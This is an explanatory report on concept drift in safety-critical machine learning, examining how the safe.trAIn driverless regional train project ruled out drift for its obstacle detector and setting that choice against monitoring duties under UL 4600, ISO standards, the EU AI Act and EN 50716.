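# Concept drift in safety-critical systems and when it can be assumed irrelevant

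## What concept drift is and how it differs from other changes in data

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a machine-learning system's inputs and the correct answers to them. A model learns this relation from past examples. If the relation later changes, the model keeps giving the answers that used to be right.

The simplest case is a frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed in operation until somebody approves an update. Until then, the same image produces the same output, even thirty years later. If the model's answers get worse over time and the computer it runs on is working correctly, the cause lies outside the model. The scene or the camera has changed, or the people in charge have changed which answers they consider correct.

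Concept drift is a maintenance problem for most machine learning systems. But when people's lives depend on a system, someone has to argue in advance that drift is under control or that it won't occur. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) ruled out concept drift as irrelevant for a driverless regional train because they assume that the obstacles on the track will not change significantly during the train's life. Whether they are right depends heavily on how concept drift is defined.

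### The driverless train and its vocabulary

The train comes from safe.trAIn, a German research project in which Siemens, several Fraunhofer institutes and other partners worked out how to argue for the safety of machine learning on regional railways. Rail engineers classify trains by grade of automation (GoA). According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, a grade 2 train runs by itself between stops, while a driver starts it and works the doors; a grade 3 train has no driver, but an attendant on board can take over; and a grade 4 train has no driving personnel on board, though a control centre can intervene. Zeller and Schnitzer are concerned with grade 4, where a machine has to do what the driver did by looking out of the window, including spotting obstacles. The project's train also runs in an open environment, where people and animals can get onto the track.

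No detector works everywhere, so its designers specify an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as kinds of weather and track infrastructure. The designers promise only that the detector will work within the ODD, so if that includes heavy rain, the detector has to cope with it.

They then have to convince an assessor with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a given use, together with the evidence and assumptions behind it. The general standard quoted in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) requires the assumptions to be explicit; railways have their own standard for safety cases, EN 50129. Schnitzer and his colleagues propose going through a list of AI safety concerns, which they define as "AI-specific, underlying issues that may negatively impact the safety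 of a system", and showing that each is absent or under control. The team may strike off concerns that don't apply to its system, such as problems with synthetic training data when there are no synthetic data. Zeller and Schnitzer strike off concept drift, claiming that it is not relevant to the train and needs no mitigation. This report calls that claim "the exclusion".

Recall is the share of real obstacles that the detector finds. A demand is an occasion on which the train meets a dangerous obstacle, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the function fails on such an occasion. For the detector, the PFD is 1 minus recall. If trains meet 1,000 obstacles and the detector finds 990 of them, recall is 99% and the PFD is 1%. Neither figure counts false alarms, so a detector that mistakes shadows for obstacles can still have perfect recall. False alarms delay trains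 and annoy passengers, and they can matter for safety too.

VDE's *Alternativen zu Dieseltriebzügen im SPNV* (2019), a German engineering association's study of replacements for diesel trains in regional service, gives 25 to 30 years as the typical design life of multiple units, the self-propelled trains used in such services. *Passenger rolling stock age explained* (2025), from the British rail regulator ORR, gives 30 to 35 years for rail vehicles in general. Some last longer. Two British operators run stock from the 1970s, and the average vehicle at one of them, Chiltern Railways, was 32 years old in March 2025.

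The exclusion therefore covers about three decades. The detector's software may change during that time, since Zeller and Schnitzer describe repeated development, assessment and operation, in which new versions could replace old ones. But each version is trained on past data, and the stated reason for the exclusion refers to the lifetime of the train.

### Three ways for the data to change

Write X for the input, here a camera image of the track ahead, and Y for the correct answer, "obstacle" or "no obstacle". The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of image and correct answer. One can split it in two ways:

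P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(X) is how often each kind of image turns up. P(Y|X), which the detector has to get right, is the probability of each correct answer given the image. In the other split, P(Y) is how often there is an obstacle, and P(X|Y) describes what scenes with or without obstacles look like. Each of these can change over time, and the name for the change depends on which one changes.

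Data drift, also called covariate shift, is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the operator moves the train from a line through open fields to one through dense forest. The camera now delivers far more dark, cluttered images, but a person in a dark image is still an obstacle. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network used to detect dangerous ground faults in power grids from voltage and current readings, where data drift is expected because temperature and humidity differ between locations and the climate is changing.

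Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. For example, after a developer builds a housing estate next to a railway line, more people take the short cut across the rails, but they look like the people who crossed before.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). Suppose that trains used to run over fallen branches below a certain size, but after a derailment the operator decides that trains must stop for these branches too. An image of such a branch on the rails looks the same as before, but its correct label has changed from "no obstacle" to "obstacle". A frozen model trained under the old rule will keep outputting "no obstacle".

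These definitions overlap, and label shift is the awkward one. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y) / P(X)

so a change in how common obstacles are will generally change P(Y|X) as well. Take a blurred upright shape far down the track, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that such an image is 200 times as likely when there is a person as when there is nothing. If one image in a thousand has a person in it, the shape is a person with a probability of about 17%. If the housing estate raises that to one image in a hundred, the probability for the very same shape is about 67%. Strictly speaking, then, the housing estate has caused some concept drift. The effect is confined to ambiguous images, because where the picture is clear the probability is close to 0 or 1 and hardly moves. It still makes sense to keep a separate name for this case, since nothing has happened to the obstacles or to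 the rules, and since its effect on safety is different.

That difference comes out if one writes recall as a formula. Let f(x) be 1 for every image x on which the detector reports an obstacle, and 0 for every other image. Then

recall = Σ P(x | Y = obstacle) · f(x)

where the sum runs over all images. For a frozen model f never changes. Pure label shift doesn't touch P(X|Y) either, so recall and PFD stay exactly where they were. What rises is the number of demands: twice as many people on the track means twice as many misses per year at the same PFD. That may well be intolerable, but the cause is the amount of exposure, and the detector is as good as it ever was.

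Data drift can raise or lower recall because it can change the kinds of images in which obstacles appear. If a larger share of obstacles now appears in dark images, and the detector misses more obstacles in the dark, recall falls even though the correct answer for each image has not changed.

Concept drift affects recall by changing which images count as obstacles. The detector in the earlier example finds 990 out of 1,000 obstacles. Under the new rule, branches also count as obstacles. Trains meet 50 branches for every 1,000 obstacles of the old kinds, and the frozen model detects none of them, so it now finds 990 out of 1,050. Recall drops to 94.3% and the PFD rises from 1% to 5.7%, nearly six times as high, even though the camera delivers the same kinds of images as before.

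### Where the term comes from

The idea of concept drift is about forty years old and comes from research on programs that learn, not from safety engineering. *Beyond Incremental Processing* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) describes STAGGER, a program that learns logical descriptions of concepts from a stream of examples while tolerating both noise (imperfect feedback) and drift (concepts that change over time). The two look alike at first, because a wrong prediction may be a fluke or the first sign that a learned rule no longer holds. If a program treats every error as drift, it will discard good rules, but if it treats every error as noise, it will keep outdated ones. "Concept drift" already appears among the key words of *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, a journal paper from the same year.

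Ten years later, *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) described a family of algorithms that keep only a window of recent examples they treat as still reliable. The algorithms also store descriptions of old concepts so they can reuse one when its context returns. A hidden context is a circumstance that affects the correct answer but isn't part of the input.

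By the time *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the field, it had spread to areas from credit scoring to spam filtering and had a standard loop. The model makes a prediction, the true answer arrives later, the model's error is computed, and the algorithm updates the model. Nearly all the advice in the literature assumes some version of this loop. A frozen obstacle detector doesn't have one, so the question for the train is whether drift matters at all, whereas the older literature is mostly about how to adapt to it.

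Gama and colleagues also illustrate the difference between "real" and "virtual" drift with a person reading property news. The reader wants a flat, so articles about homes are relevant and articles about holiday houses are not. If the portal gets a new editor with a different writing style, the inputs change but the reader's interests don't. If the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, the same articles keep coming, but those about holiday houses become relevant and those about homes no longer are. This is real drift, a change in P(Y|X), with or without a change in P(X). Gama and colleagues use "virtual drift" for a change in P(X), which in the pure case leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. They specify this because earlier writers had used the term in several incompatible ways. It originally meant that the concept seemed to change only because the training data had represented it incompletely.

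There is a further classification, by how the change unfolds in time. It applies to every kind of change described so far:

- Sudden drift is a switch from one state to another. Gama and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant where somebody replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. On the railway, a new rule about branches that takes effect on a fixed date is sudden concept drift.
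- Incremental drift passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out, or a camera lens gets a little more scratched every month.
- Gradual drift, in the technical sense, is a period in which the old state and the new one alternate, with the new one turning up more and more often. If track workers get new protective clothing over several years, images of the old and the new will mix until the old disappears.
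- Recurring drift brings back an earlier state. Snow does this every winter.

A single odd event, such as one mattress on the line, is an outlier rather than drift, and Gama and colleagues stress that an algorithm should not adapt to it. The time pattern of drift also matters for testing. A year-long trial will catch recurring seasonal changes but will provide very little evidence about an incremental change that takes fifteen years to become significant.

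### One term, two usages

So far "concept drift" has meant a change in P(Y|X). Much of the literature uses the term far more broadly, and the survey by Gama and colleagues, which many people cite for the definition, uses it in both senses. In the abstract, they describe concept drift as primarily a change in the relation between inputs and target. But they formally define it as any difference in the joint distribution P(X,Y) between two points in time, which includes data drift and label shift. In a footnote, they explain that "real" concept drift is one type and that the other types also count as concept drift.

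Hinder and colleagues (2024), in *One or two things we know about concept drift*, use the wide definition, in which drift is any change in the distribution that generates the data, whether its source is the process under observation, the environment or the sensors. They note that some people call virtual drift "data drift" and reserve "concept drift" for real drift, while others use "concept shift" for abrupt changes and "concept drift" only for continuous ones. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* avoids the term "concept drift" because of this confusion.

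The engineers behind the train use the narrow sense. Schnitzer and colleagues list data drift and concept drift as separate hazards in their 2023 hazard list, from which the train's list is derived. They define data drift as a difference between the inputs in operation and those in training, and concept drift as a change in the relationship between "input variables and model output". The relationship between a frozen model's input and its own output cannot change, so they presumably mean the correct output, which makes their definition a change in P(Y|X). Zeller and Schnitzer also keep the two hazards separate in 2025. They require a monitor that watches the detector in operation for data drift, and remove only concept drift from the list.

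Concept drift in the wide sense is relevant to the train, and nobody involved claims otherwise. According to Hinder and colleagues, there is no drift in this sense exactly when the data are statistically independent of time, so that an image would give no clue about when the camera recorded it. A single snowy image from a regional train shows that this condition fails, because the snow suggests the season. Someone who learned the term from Gama's formal definition will therefore find it absurd to read that concept drift is "not relevant" to an outdoor vision system.

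The narrow version of the condition is much weaker, requiring only that the correct answer be independent of time *given the input*. The date may help you a lot in predicting what images to expect, but once you have the image, knowing the date doesn't help you tell whether it contains an obstacle. Snow is no counterexample, because a person in the snow is an obstacle in January and would be one in July. A sensible engineer could hold that this condition is met for people on railway tracks, so it is the one worth examining. From here on, "concept drift" means only a change over time in P(Y|X), except in discussion of sources that use the term more widely.

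The narrow sense of concept drift leaves out some changes that harm a model and includes some that don't. Hinder and colleagues point to proofs that purely virtual drift can change the decision boundary of the best available model, and that real drift can leave both the boundary and the error rate of that model unchanged. The picture Gama and colleagues use to illustrate the types of drift is therefore too simple, because in it only real drift moves the boundary between the classes and makes the old model obsolete. The proofs assume a model family of limited flexibility. For example, if a model can only draw straight lines and the true border between two classes is curved, the best line depends on where most of the inputs lie, so it moves when they do. A change in P(Y|X) can also be harmless. If the probability that a certain shape is an obstacle rises from 90% to 95%, the train should brake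 in either case. An engineer who has shown that P(Y|X) will not change for thirty years has therefore shown that the right answers will stay the same, but still has to show that the detector will keep finding them.

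## The argument for ruling concept drift out: the driverless regional train

Zeller and Schnitzer rule out concept drift in one sentence, the last before the conclusion of their eight-page conference paper. They assume that the obstacles will not change significantly and add only an example in brackets: "a human will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train".

The argument for ruling out drift is better than the example of evolution suggests, since evolution is not what people who worry about drift are worried about. How strong the argument needs to be depends on what the project was trying to prove.

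### The project and its safety target

The safe.trAIn project ran from January 2022 to March 2025, three months longer than planned, partly because test data arrived late. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, lists sixteen partners besides Siemens Mobility, including the German standards body DIN and three TÜV organisations, which inspect and certify technical systems. Driverless metros have been running for more than ten years, but only in closed environments, and no product existed for driverless trains on open lines.

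The partners wanted a prototype and the concept of a safety case rather than such a product, and Meller and colleagues state that they were not aiming for a complete safety case. The exclusion has therefore never been relied on for a train carrying passengers. It is one line in a worked example, though Siemens Mobility intends to build on the example in later projects.

The train must detect people on the track and large objects that could endanger the train and therefore its passengers. Both tasks come from the human driver's job, because Deutsche Bahn's rules require drivers to watch the line for irregularities that might endanger the train. The partners started with people because they could draw on data and experience from the car industry. They turned to large objects in the second half of the project, and first had to work out how to define them. For training, they used a public railway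 dataset from 2023 and older Siemens recordings. For testing, they used synthetic images and recordings from a railway site in Berlin-Spandau, where a test vehicle approached dummies of people and cars.

According to Meller and colleagues, regional trains meet dangerous obstacles less than once a year. A failure rate per hour would therefore give an assessor very little information, because the detector could miss everything for months without causing an accident. For this reason, the project set its reliability target as a probability of failure on demand.

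Safety experts derived the number with event trees. An event tree starts from a dangerous event, here an obstacle on the track, and branches wherever things can go well or badly, with a probability on each branch. Reduced to a single line, a calculation of this kind looks like this:

accidents per year = demands per year · PFD · probability that a miss causes harm

Given a tolerable number of accidents and estimates of the other two quantities, the equation gives the highest acceptable PFD. The experts arrived at 1%, so the detector may miss at most one dangerous obstacle in a hundred. Meller and colleagues equate this with safety integrity level 2 on a scale of 1 to 4, the same level that an earlier project on acceptable risk for driverless trains had reached. The figure also matches a human train driver's probability of error, for which they cite work by Hinzen from 1993.

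The 1% target depends on how rare dangerous encounters are today. If label shift made them more common, the experts would have to set a stricter target, even if concept drift had been ruled out.

The target also applies for as long as the detector stays in service. The tests measure recall on recordings from only a few years, but the safety case relies on the result for that whole time. The margin for error is also small. If the tests show a PFD of 0.8%, the detector meets the target only as long as new kinds of obstacle that it always misses make up no more than about one in 500 dangerous obstacles.

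Redundancy protects less well against concept drift than against independent errors. The project's design combines several sensors and several detectors, some of which don't use machine learning. Two detectors that each miss 10% of obstacles would together miss only 1% if their misses are independent and an alarm from either one is enough. But if the operator changes what counts as an obstacle, every detector trained under the old rule will be wrong about the same objects from the same day. A detector without machine learning that reports anything large in front of the train might still catch the large ones.

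### Working through the list of concerns

The partners first looked for a standard to follow. They reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other documents, but for most of them there was too little experience to say how to apply them to an AI-based train. One railway software standard, EN 50716, explicitly recommends against using AI, according to Meller and colleagues. So the partners kept the usual railway structure for a safety case and, for the AI parts, added the list of AI safety concerns and the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, a method for working through that list.

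Schnitzer and colleagues describe four steps and try them out on the track detector, a neural network that marks which pixels of an image belong to the track. The first step is to list the concerns that apply to the system. One is inaccurate data labels, meaning that the people or programs that labeled the training images marked the wrong pixels.

The team then breaks each concern down into goals for this system. For inaccurate labels, the goals are to have a labelling process that produces accurate labels, to check how much wrong labels harm the model, and to detect suspicious labels automatically.

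Next, the team turns each goal into requirements that an assessor can verify with a yes or no. For example, one requirement is that human inspectors have reviewed more than a fixed percentage of the labels. Another is that when the team trains the same model once with accurate labels and once with deliberately corrupted ones, the difference in performance stays below a threshold.

In the last step the team applies the metrics, repairs whatever falls short, and measures again until the system meets every requirement.

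Most of the thinking happens when the team breaks a concern down. For example, one annotator may take "track" to mean the metal rails and another the whole structure, and a team that stops at "inaccurate data labels" will miss this. Schnitzer and colleagues admit that something can get lost when a concern is broken down. They also point out that addressing every concern does not give an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm. The evidence for the 1% therefore has to come from testing, and the work on the concerns gives people a reason to trust the tests.

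The train's list has 22 concerns, two fewer than the hazard list in the 2023 framework *AI Hazard Management*. It omits three of the framework's hazards (degree of automation, users' privacy and the deliberate poisoning of training data), adds "integration issues" and, like the framework's list, ends with concept drift.

Zeller and Schnitzer name tests, reviews, documentation or other methods that can deal with 17 of the 22 concerns. They report that the project could not demonstrate a sufficient mitigation for four others: the gap between synthetic and real data, unreliability in corner cases, uncertainty, and data drift. Concept drift is the only concern they declare irrelevant.

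The monitor they require for data drift must automatically detect, in real time, both a significant drop in the model's performance and significant changes in its inputs. Methods for both exist in the literature, but nobody had applied them to this train. Corner cases and uncertainty also still need reliable monitoring in operation, so three of the four open concerns depend on much the same missing component.

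The project did develop monitors for other purposes. Meller and colleagues make monitoring in operation one of the five pillars of their safety strategy and describe a supervisor that checks whether the list of detected objects makes sense and is continuous over time. This check may catch an object that vanishes from one moment to the next, but it doesn't test whether current images still resemble the training data.

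Zeller and Schnitzer's paper doesn't look entirely consistent on concept drift. They introduce the 22 concerns as relevant to a driverless train but later call concept drift, one of the 22, not relevant. They also use it as their example of a problem that may arise only after deployment, and their introduction describes the open world in which the train runs as "prone to changes during its lifecycle". This last point is compatible with ruling out concept drift, but only if they mean that the images will change and the right answers won't.

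### The argument in its strongest form

Zeller and Schnitzer give one reason, and on its own it isn't enough to reach their conclusion. The following version is a reconstruction, with the premises that someone defending the exclusion would need:

1. The things the train has to detect keep their appearance.
2. The definition of what it has to detect stays fixed.
3. The sensor data settle whether such a thing is present.
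4. Every other change is data drift, and another part of the safety case handles it.

Only the claim about appearance is in the published sentence, or something close to it.

A little notation shows how the premises work together. Let c stand for what is actually in the train's path, such as a person, a car, a tree or nothing. Let r(c) be 1 if the rules count c as an obstacle and 0 if they don't. For an image x,

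P(Y = obstacle | x) = Σ r(c) · P(c | x)

where the sum runs over all the kinds of thing that might be there. A fixed definition means that r never changes. That leaves P(c|x), the probability that the image shows a person, a car and so on. By Bayes' rule,

P(c | x) = P(c) · P(x | c) / P(x)

If the sensor data are unambiguous, only one class of object could have produced the image. P(x|c) is then zero for every other class, and P(c|x) is 1 for the one possible class, however common or rare it is. Label shift therefore does not change the correct label of a clear image, even if people on the track become ten times as common.

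Stable appearance means that the result also holds over time. If only a person could have produced an image in 2025, only a person could produce it in 2055. The probability for each image is therefore fixed at 0 or 1, so there is no concept drift. New fashions, taller trees beside the line and hotter summers only change how often each kind of image occurs.

The safety case needs the premise about data drift because, without it, a change could harm the detector and be nobody's responsibility. The right answers would stay the same even without this premise.

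This is a respectable argument, and each premise has something going for it.

Human bodies, trees and landslides won't look noticeably different in thirty years, which is only about one human generation. Cars will, but a detector for large objects may not have to identify them, since any object that is big enough is dangerous. Siemens Mobility built its detector for large objects on foundation models, which are general-purpose networks trained on very broad data. That should make it less dependent on a catalogue of familiar objects.

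The definition also has a stable core, because trains will still kill people and will still derail when they hit something heavy enough. It is less stable at the edges, where the operator can change it. Meller and colleagues plan for a black list of objects to which the train must react and a white list of objects it may ignore, and leave it to the operator to fill in both. However, the project's architecture separates detecting objects from assessing the situation. If the software consults the lists only after the detector has labelled the object, the operator can move fallen branches from one list to the other by changing a setting, without retraining the detector, because the label "branch" remains correct. This is probably the best defence of the exclusion, but it works only for things the detector has learned to report, because the software can't look up an object that the detector doesn't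 detect.

Human drivers do the job with their eyes. The train's sensors are cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software updates its estimate of every object with each new measurement, so it can usually tell a little later whether a blurred upright shape far down the track is a person or a signpost. For safety, it has to do this while there is still time to brake.

The claim that something else handles all the other changes was the weakest when the project ended. The project had no working monitor for data drift, so the part of the safety case meant to cover those changes was still empty. A research project can reasonably leave the monitor to whoever builds the real train, but the exclusion of concept drift then depends on that monitor, and Zeller and Schnitzer don't make the exclusion conditional on anything.

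### What the exclusion saves

Although the train needs a monitor for data drift anyway, excluding concept drift is still useful, mainly because concept drift is far harder to detect.

A monitor that compares today's images with the training images needs only images, but it cannot detect the change of rule about fallen branches because the camera delivers the same images as before. To find out that the detector's answers have become wrong, somebody has to collect fresh labels in service. Labelling to the standard of a safety case is slow. For the track detector alone, Schnitzer and colleagues call for written guidelines, a knowledge test for the people who apply them, and human inspection of a substantial share of the labels.

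Most of that effort would go into pictures of empty track. If a train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, thirty years of service would produce fewer than thirty real cases per train. The operator could stage encounters with dummies instead, but staged tests only include obstacles somebody has thought of.

If the labels revealed a change, the developers would have to relabel their old recordings, retrain the model and repeat the entire assurance process, which Meller and colleagues require after every change to the model or the data.

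Zeller and Schnitzer want the monitor for data drift to detect falling performance as well as changing inputs. A monitor that measured performance directly would also catch concept drift, because recall drops whatever the cause, and there would be little point in excluding concept drift. But nobody can measure recall without the right answers. The usual substitutes, such as the model's confidence in its output, miss concept drift because a frozen model's confidence about the branch stays the same when the rule changes.

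Ruling out concept drift saves a great deal of work, probably more than any other line in the paper. That explains why a team would want to make the assumption, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

### Whether one sentence is enough

There is nothing improper about excluding a concern. The project excluded another risk in a more careful way, and the comparison is instructive.

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to fool a model, for instance by altering pixels or placing a specially designed pattern in the scene. Schnitzer and colleagues include such attacks under the concern "lack of robustness", which they break down into three goals for the track detector. One is robustness against the conditions specified in the ODD, such as bad weather, sensor noise and dust on the lens. Another is to search for weaknesses that nobody has anticipated. The third is to argue that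 robustness against attacks is not relevant here. The verifiable requirement for this third goal is that the team provides the argument and a group with expertise in safety, AI and the application approves it.

They give two reasons for excluding attacks on the model. The likelihood of such an attack is negligible according to the system's risk analysis, and even researchers doubt whether testing and hardening a model against attacks does much good. The second reason is odd, because weak defences don't make an attack less likely. But an assessor can at least see both reasons and object to either. The exclusion also covers only attacks, and the system must still pass tests for weather, noise and dirt.

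Zeller and Schnitzer ruled out concept drift as a whole, apparently without breaking the concern down. If they had, they would probably have arrived at something like the four premises, and different people could have checked them. The operator would know how often the rules about obstacles have changed in the past thirty years, and the sensor engineers would know at what distance a person and a signpost look alike.

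*AI Hazard Management*, by Schnitzer and colleagues, also requires the team to document every decision to include or exclude a hazard and justify it "with a clear argumentation". Domain experts and data scientists are supposed to make the decision together and repeat the process at every stage of the system's life. The framework assigns concept drift to the last stage, monitoring and maintenance, so an exclusion made before the train entered service would be reviewed once it was running. Schnitzer is an author of this framework, of the Landscape method and of the paper with the exclusion, so it is fair to hold the exclusion to that standard.

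The framework's own example of an exclusion is much easier to check. For a power-grid system, the team rules out discriminatory bias in the data because the data consist only of voltages and currents, which anyone can confirm by opening the files. The exclusion of concept drift is a forecast for about thirty years, so it can't be checked this way. One would expect more argument for it than for the power-grid exclusion, but the only support given is a subordinate clause and an example.

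The published sentence partly meets the standard. It documents the decision and gives a reason, and the words "we assume" mark that reason as an assumption, as a safety case should. But it falls short of a "clear argumentation". Its example covers people, which is only one of the two detection tasks, and leaves out cars, machinery and anything else that might be lying on the track in 2050. Zeller and Schnitzer don't mention who defines an obstacle, whether the images are always clear enough, or that they are relying on a monitor the project did not have. They also don't report that anybody reviewed and approved the exclusion.

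In fairness, the paper covers 22 concerns in eight pages and gives most of them no more than a sentence or two. The project also produced validation reports for individual AI components, which discuss test results in light of the concerns and may contain a fuller argument. In Siemens Mobility's final report, Meller and colleagues explain in detail how the project dealt with inaccurate labels, but their chapters on the concerns, the safety case and the tests don't discuss drift. They report that the TÜV organisations assessed the safety concept and found the general approach plausible and comprehensible, with reservations because the system was still a prototype. They don't report any TÜV verdict on excluding concept drift.

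## The argument for presuming change and monitoring for it

Engineers can check only for changes that somebody has thought of, such as a change in how people look by 2055. Those who presume change hold that this is reason enough to monitor a deployed model for as long as it runs, however convincing the argument that its target will stay the same.

*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* points out that a safety case written before a system enters service inevitably rests on predictions and assumptions, some of which may prove wrong despite the engineers' best efforts. The assumption that concept drift is irrelevant is such a prediction.

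Even if each change that people can think of is unlikely, the chance that at least one happens can be too high to dismiss. Suppose an engineer lists fifty changes that could alter the right answers, and each has a 1% chance of happening during the train's life (the numbers are invented). If the changes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Any changes missing from the list would add to that chance.

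The two possible mistakes also have very different costs. An operator who monitors a detector whose target never changes has wasted some money. An operator who wrongly rules out change runs trains with an unknown PFD, possibly for decades. Roughly, monitoring pays if

p · d · L > C

where p is the chance that the assumption fails during the train's life, d is the chance that the monitor reveals the failure in time, L is the harm this prevents, and C is the cost of monitoring, including false alarms.

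The argument about unforeseen changes gives good reason to think that p is higher than the developers believe, but it doesn't raise d, because a monitor also measures only what somebody decided to measure. Comparing images, for example, would miss the new rule about fallen branches. Anyone worried about unforeseen changes should therefore watch outcomes, such as collisions and near misses, at least as closely as inputs.

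### Road vehicles, aircraft and medical devices

The idea is well developed for self-driving cars. UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous products, which the engineer Philip Koopman helped to write. According to UL, the organisation behind it, the standard prescribes topics that a safety case must address but contains no pass/fail criteria for safety. It also requires a set of safety performance indicators (SPIs), which link the safety case to data from operation. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that a safety case needs this link because a change in the environment can make a design-stage assumption false and leave a gap in the argument.

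UL 4600 defines SPIs broadly, as performance metrics that relate specifically to safety. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Koopman explains that SPIs include lagging metrics, such as the number of collisions in real operation, and leading ones, such as the number of pedestrians that a single sensor channel fails to detect. He finds the definition too general and prefers to tie each indicator to a threshold and a particular claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds and somebody has to find out why.

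For the train, one claim is that the detector misses at most one dangerous obstacle in a hundred. Collisions are a lagging indicator that this claim has failed, but monitoring should reveal the problem before one happens. A leading indicator would be how often the lidar picks up a person on the track whom the camera's detector missed. This needs no human labels, because the lidar is used to check the detector.

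An indicator can also directly measure whether an assumption still holds. For the exclusion, the operator could count changes to its rules about what trains must stop for, with a threshold of zero. This would take almost no effort and would detect the new rule about branches.

Other texts for road vehicles extend safety work beyond release. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise although nothing is broken, for instance because a camera can't cope with low sun. It requires manufacturers to set up a process for monitoring vehicles in the field and dealing with newly discovered hazards. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, also covers measures during operation. In Britain, the transport research company TRL has proposed that manufacturers of automated vehicles report to the regulator immediately if an event shows that a safety case no longer holds. They would send other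 monitoring data periodically so that the regulator can look for trends.

In 2021, the European aviation regulator, EASA, published a concept paper on machine learning. It describes a "learning assurance" process, in which applicants show that they have found and corrected errors in the data-driven learning. Most of that work happens before approval, but in its guidance EASA also asks applicants to plan which data they will record in service so that they can keep assessing safety.

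The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the modifications they intend to make to a model, how they will develop and test them, and the risks involved. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each one. This is a sensible way to make updates easier, but it only helps with changes that somebody foresaw. In 2025 the FDA also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It mentioned concept drift as one of the things that can make performance worse, but its request for comments created no requirements.

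### A duty to monitor is not a duty to deal with concept drift

Most of these texts require somebody to monitor how safely a system performs in service. That duty applies whether or not concept drift is possible, because performance can fall for many other reasons, such as a scratched lens or a new type of weather. Even if Zeller and Schnitzer are right that the correct answers will never change, an operator working to UL 4600 would still have to monitor the system.

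The safe.trAIn project's list of concerns, by contrast, names concept drift, so a team can exclude it. The standards therefore don't refute the exclusion. They do prevent a developer from using it to justify not monitoring at all, but nobody on the train project proposed that.

An operator can fulfil a general duty to monitor by, for example, counting collisions, which are rare, and tracking image brightness, yet still miss concept drift. Read strictly, a duty to "monitor performance" would require labelling new data from service, which would bring back most of the work that excluding concept drift is meant to save.

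### The EU AI Act and its exception for trains

Article 72 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention concept drift, but it requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring throughout a system's lifetime, following a documented plan, and to check whether the system still complies with the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, reproduces the definition of post-market monitoring: all the activities by which providers collect and review experience from the use of their AI systems, in order to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

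Whether Article 72 applies to a product depends on where Annex I lists the law that governs it. For products under the laws in Section A, the Act applies alongside the product law, as the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. For products under the laws in Section B, Article 2(2) excludes nearly all of the Act, including Article 72. The main exceptions are the rule for classifying systems as high-risk, one further article and the Act's closing provisions. The main EU directive on the rail system, Directive 2016/797, is in Section B, so Article 72 does not apply to an obstacle detector governed by that directive, even if the detector is supposed to keep a train from hitting people.

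The Act can still affect trains indirectly. One of its closing provisions amends the rail directive so that future EU rail rules on AI safety components must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, data quality, logging and accuracy. The article on risk management refers to data from post-market monitoring, so a version of the monitoring duty might enter rail law. Until the EU writes such rules, a train manufacturer has no duty under Article 72.

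The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems but didn't change this. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Section A. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the August 2028 date for sectoral legislation in Annex I without distinguishing between the sections. A train manufacturer who read only that summary might wrongly expect to come under Article 72 in 2028.

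### What railway standards say about machine learning

Railway standards contain very little about how to maintain a model once it is running, which is a gap if sector law is supposed to cover this.

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software (CENELEC, *Railway Applications*, 2023), lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as "not recommended" at all four safety integrity levels, including level 2, which the train's developers aimed for. Developers can still use a technique that is "not recommended", but they have to explain why in the software quality assurance plan.

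An annex describes four challenges that nobody can yet be confident of solving. Developers must ensure that the training data are complete and accurate enough, verify software whose structure they can't analyse, and show that the model has learned the correct function when it has only a statistical approximation. The fourth challenge is that tiny changes to an image can completely change the model's answer, because the model relies on correlations rather than causes.

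Drift isn't one of the four, but the challenge about training data includes a version of it. CENELEC wants enough cases in the training data to make it "sufficiently unlikely" that a situation missing from them will occur in practice. For a train, that means over the next thirty years, so a dataset could meet this condition in 2030 and fail it in 2050 even if nobody changed the data. The annex doesn't discuss how long the training data have to remain representative.

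The standard's chapter on maintenance mostly covers what happens after somebody reports a problem. The software's maintainers must analyse how each reported problem affects safety and take measures in proportion to the risk while they look for a solution. This is useful once someone knows that the detector is missing things, but if it silently misses a new kind of obstacle, nobody reports the problem until there is an accident or a near miss.

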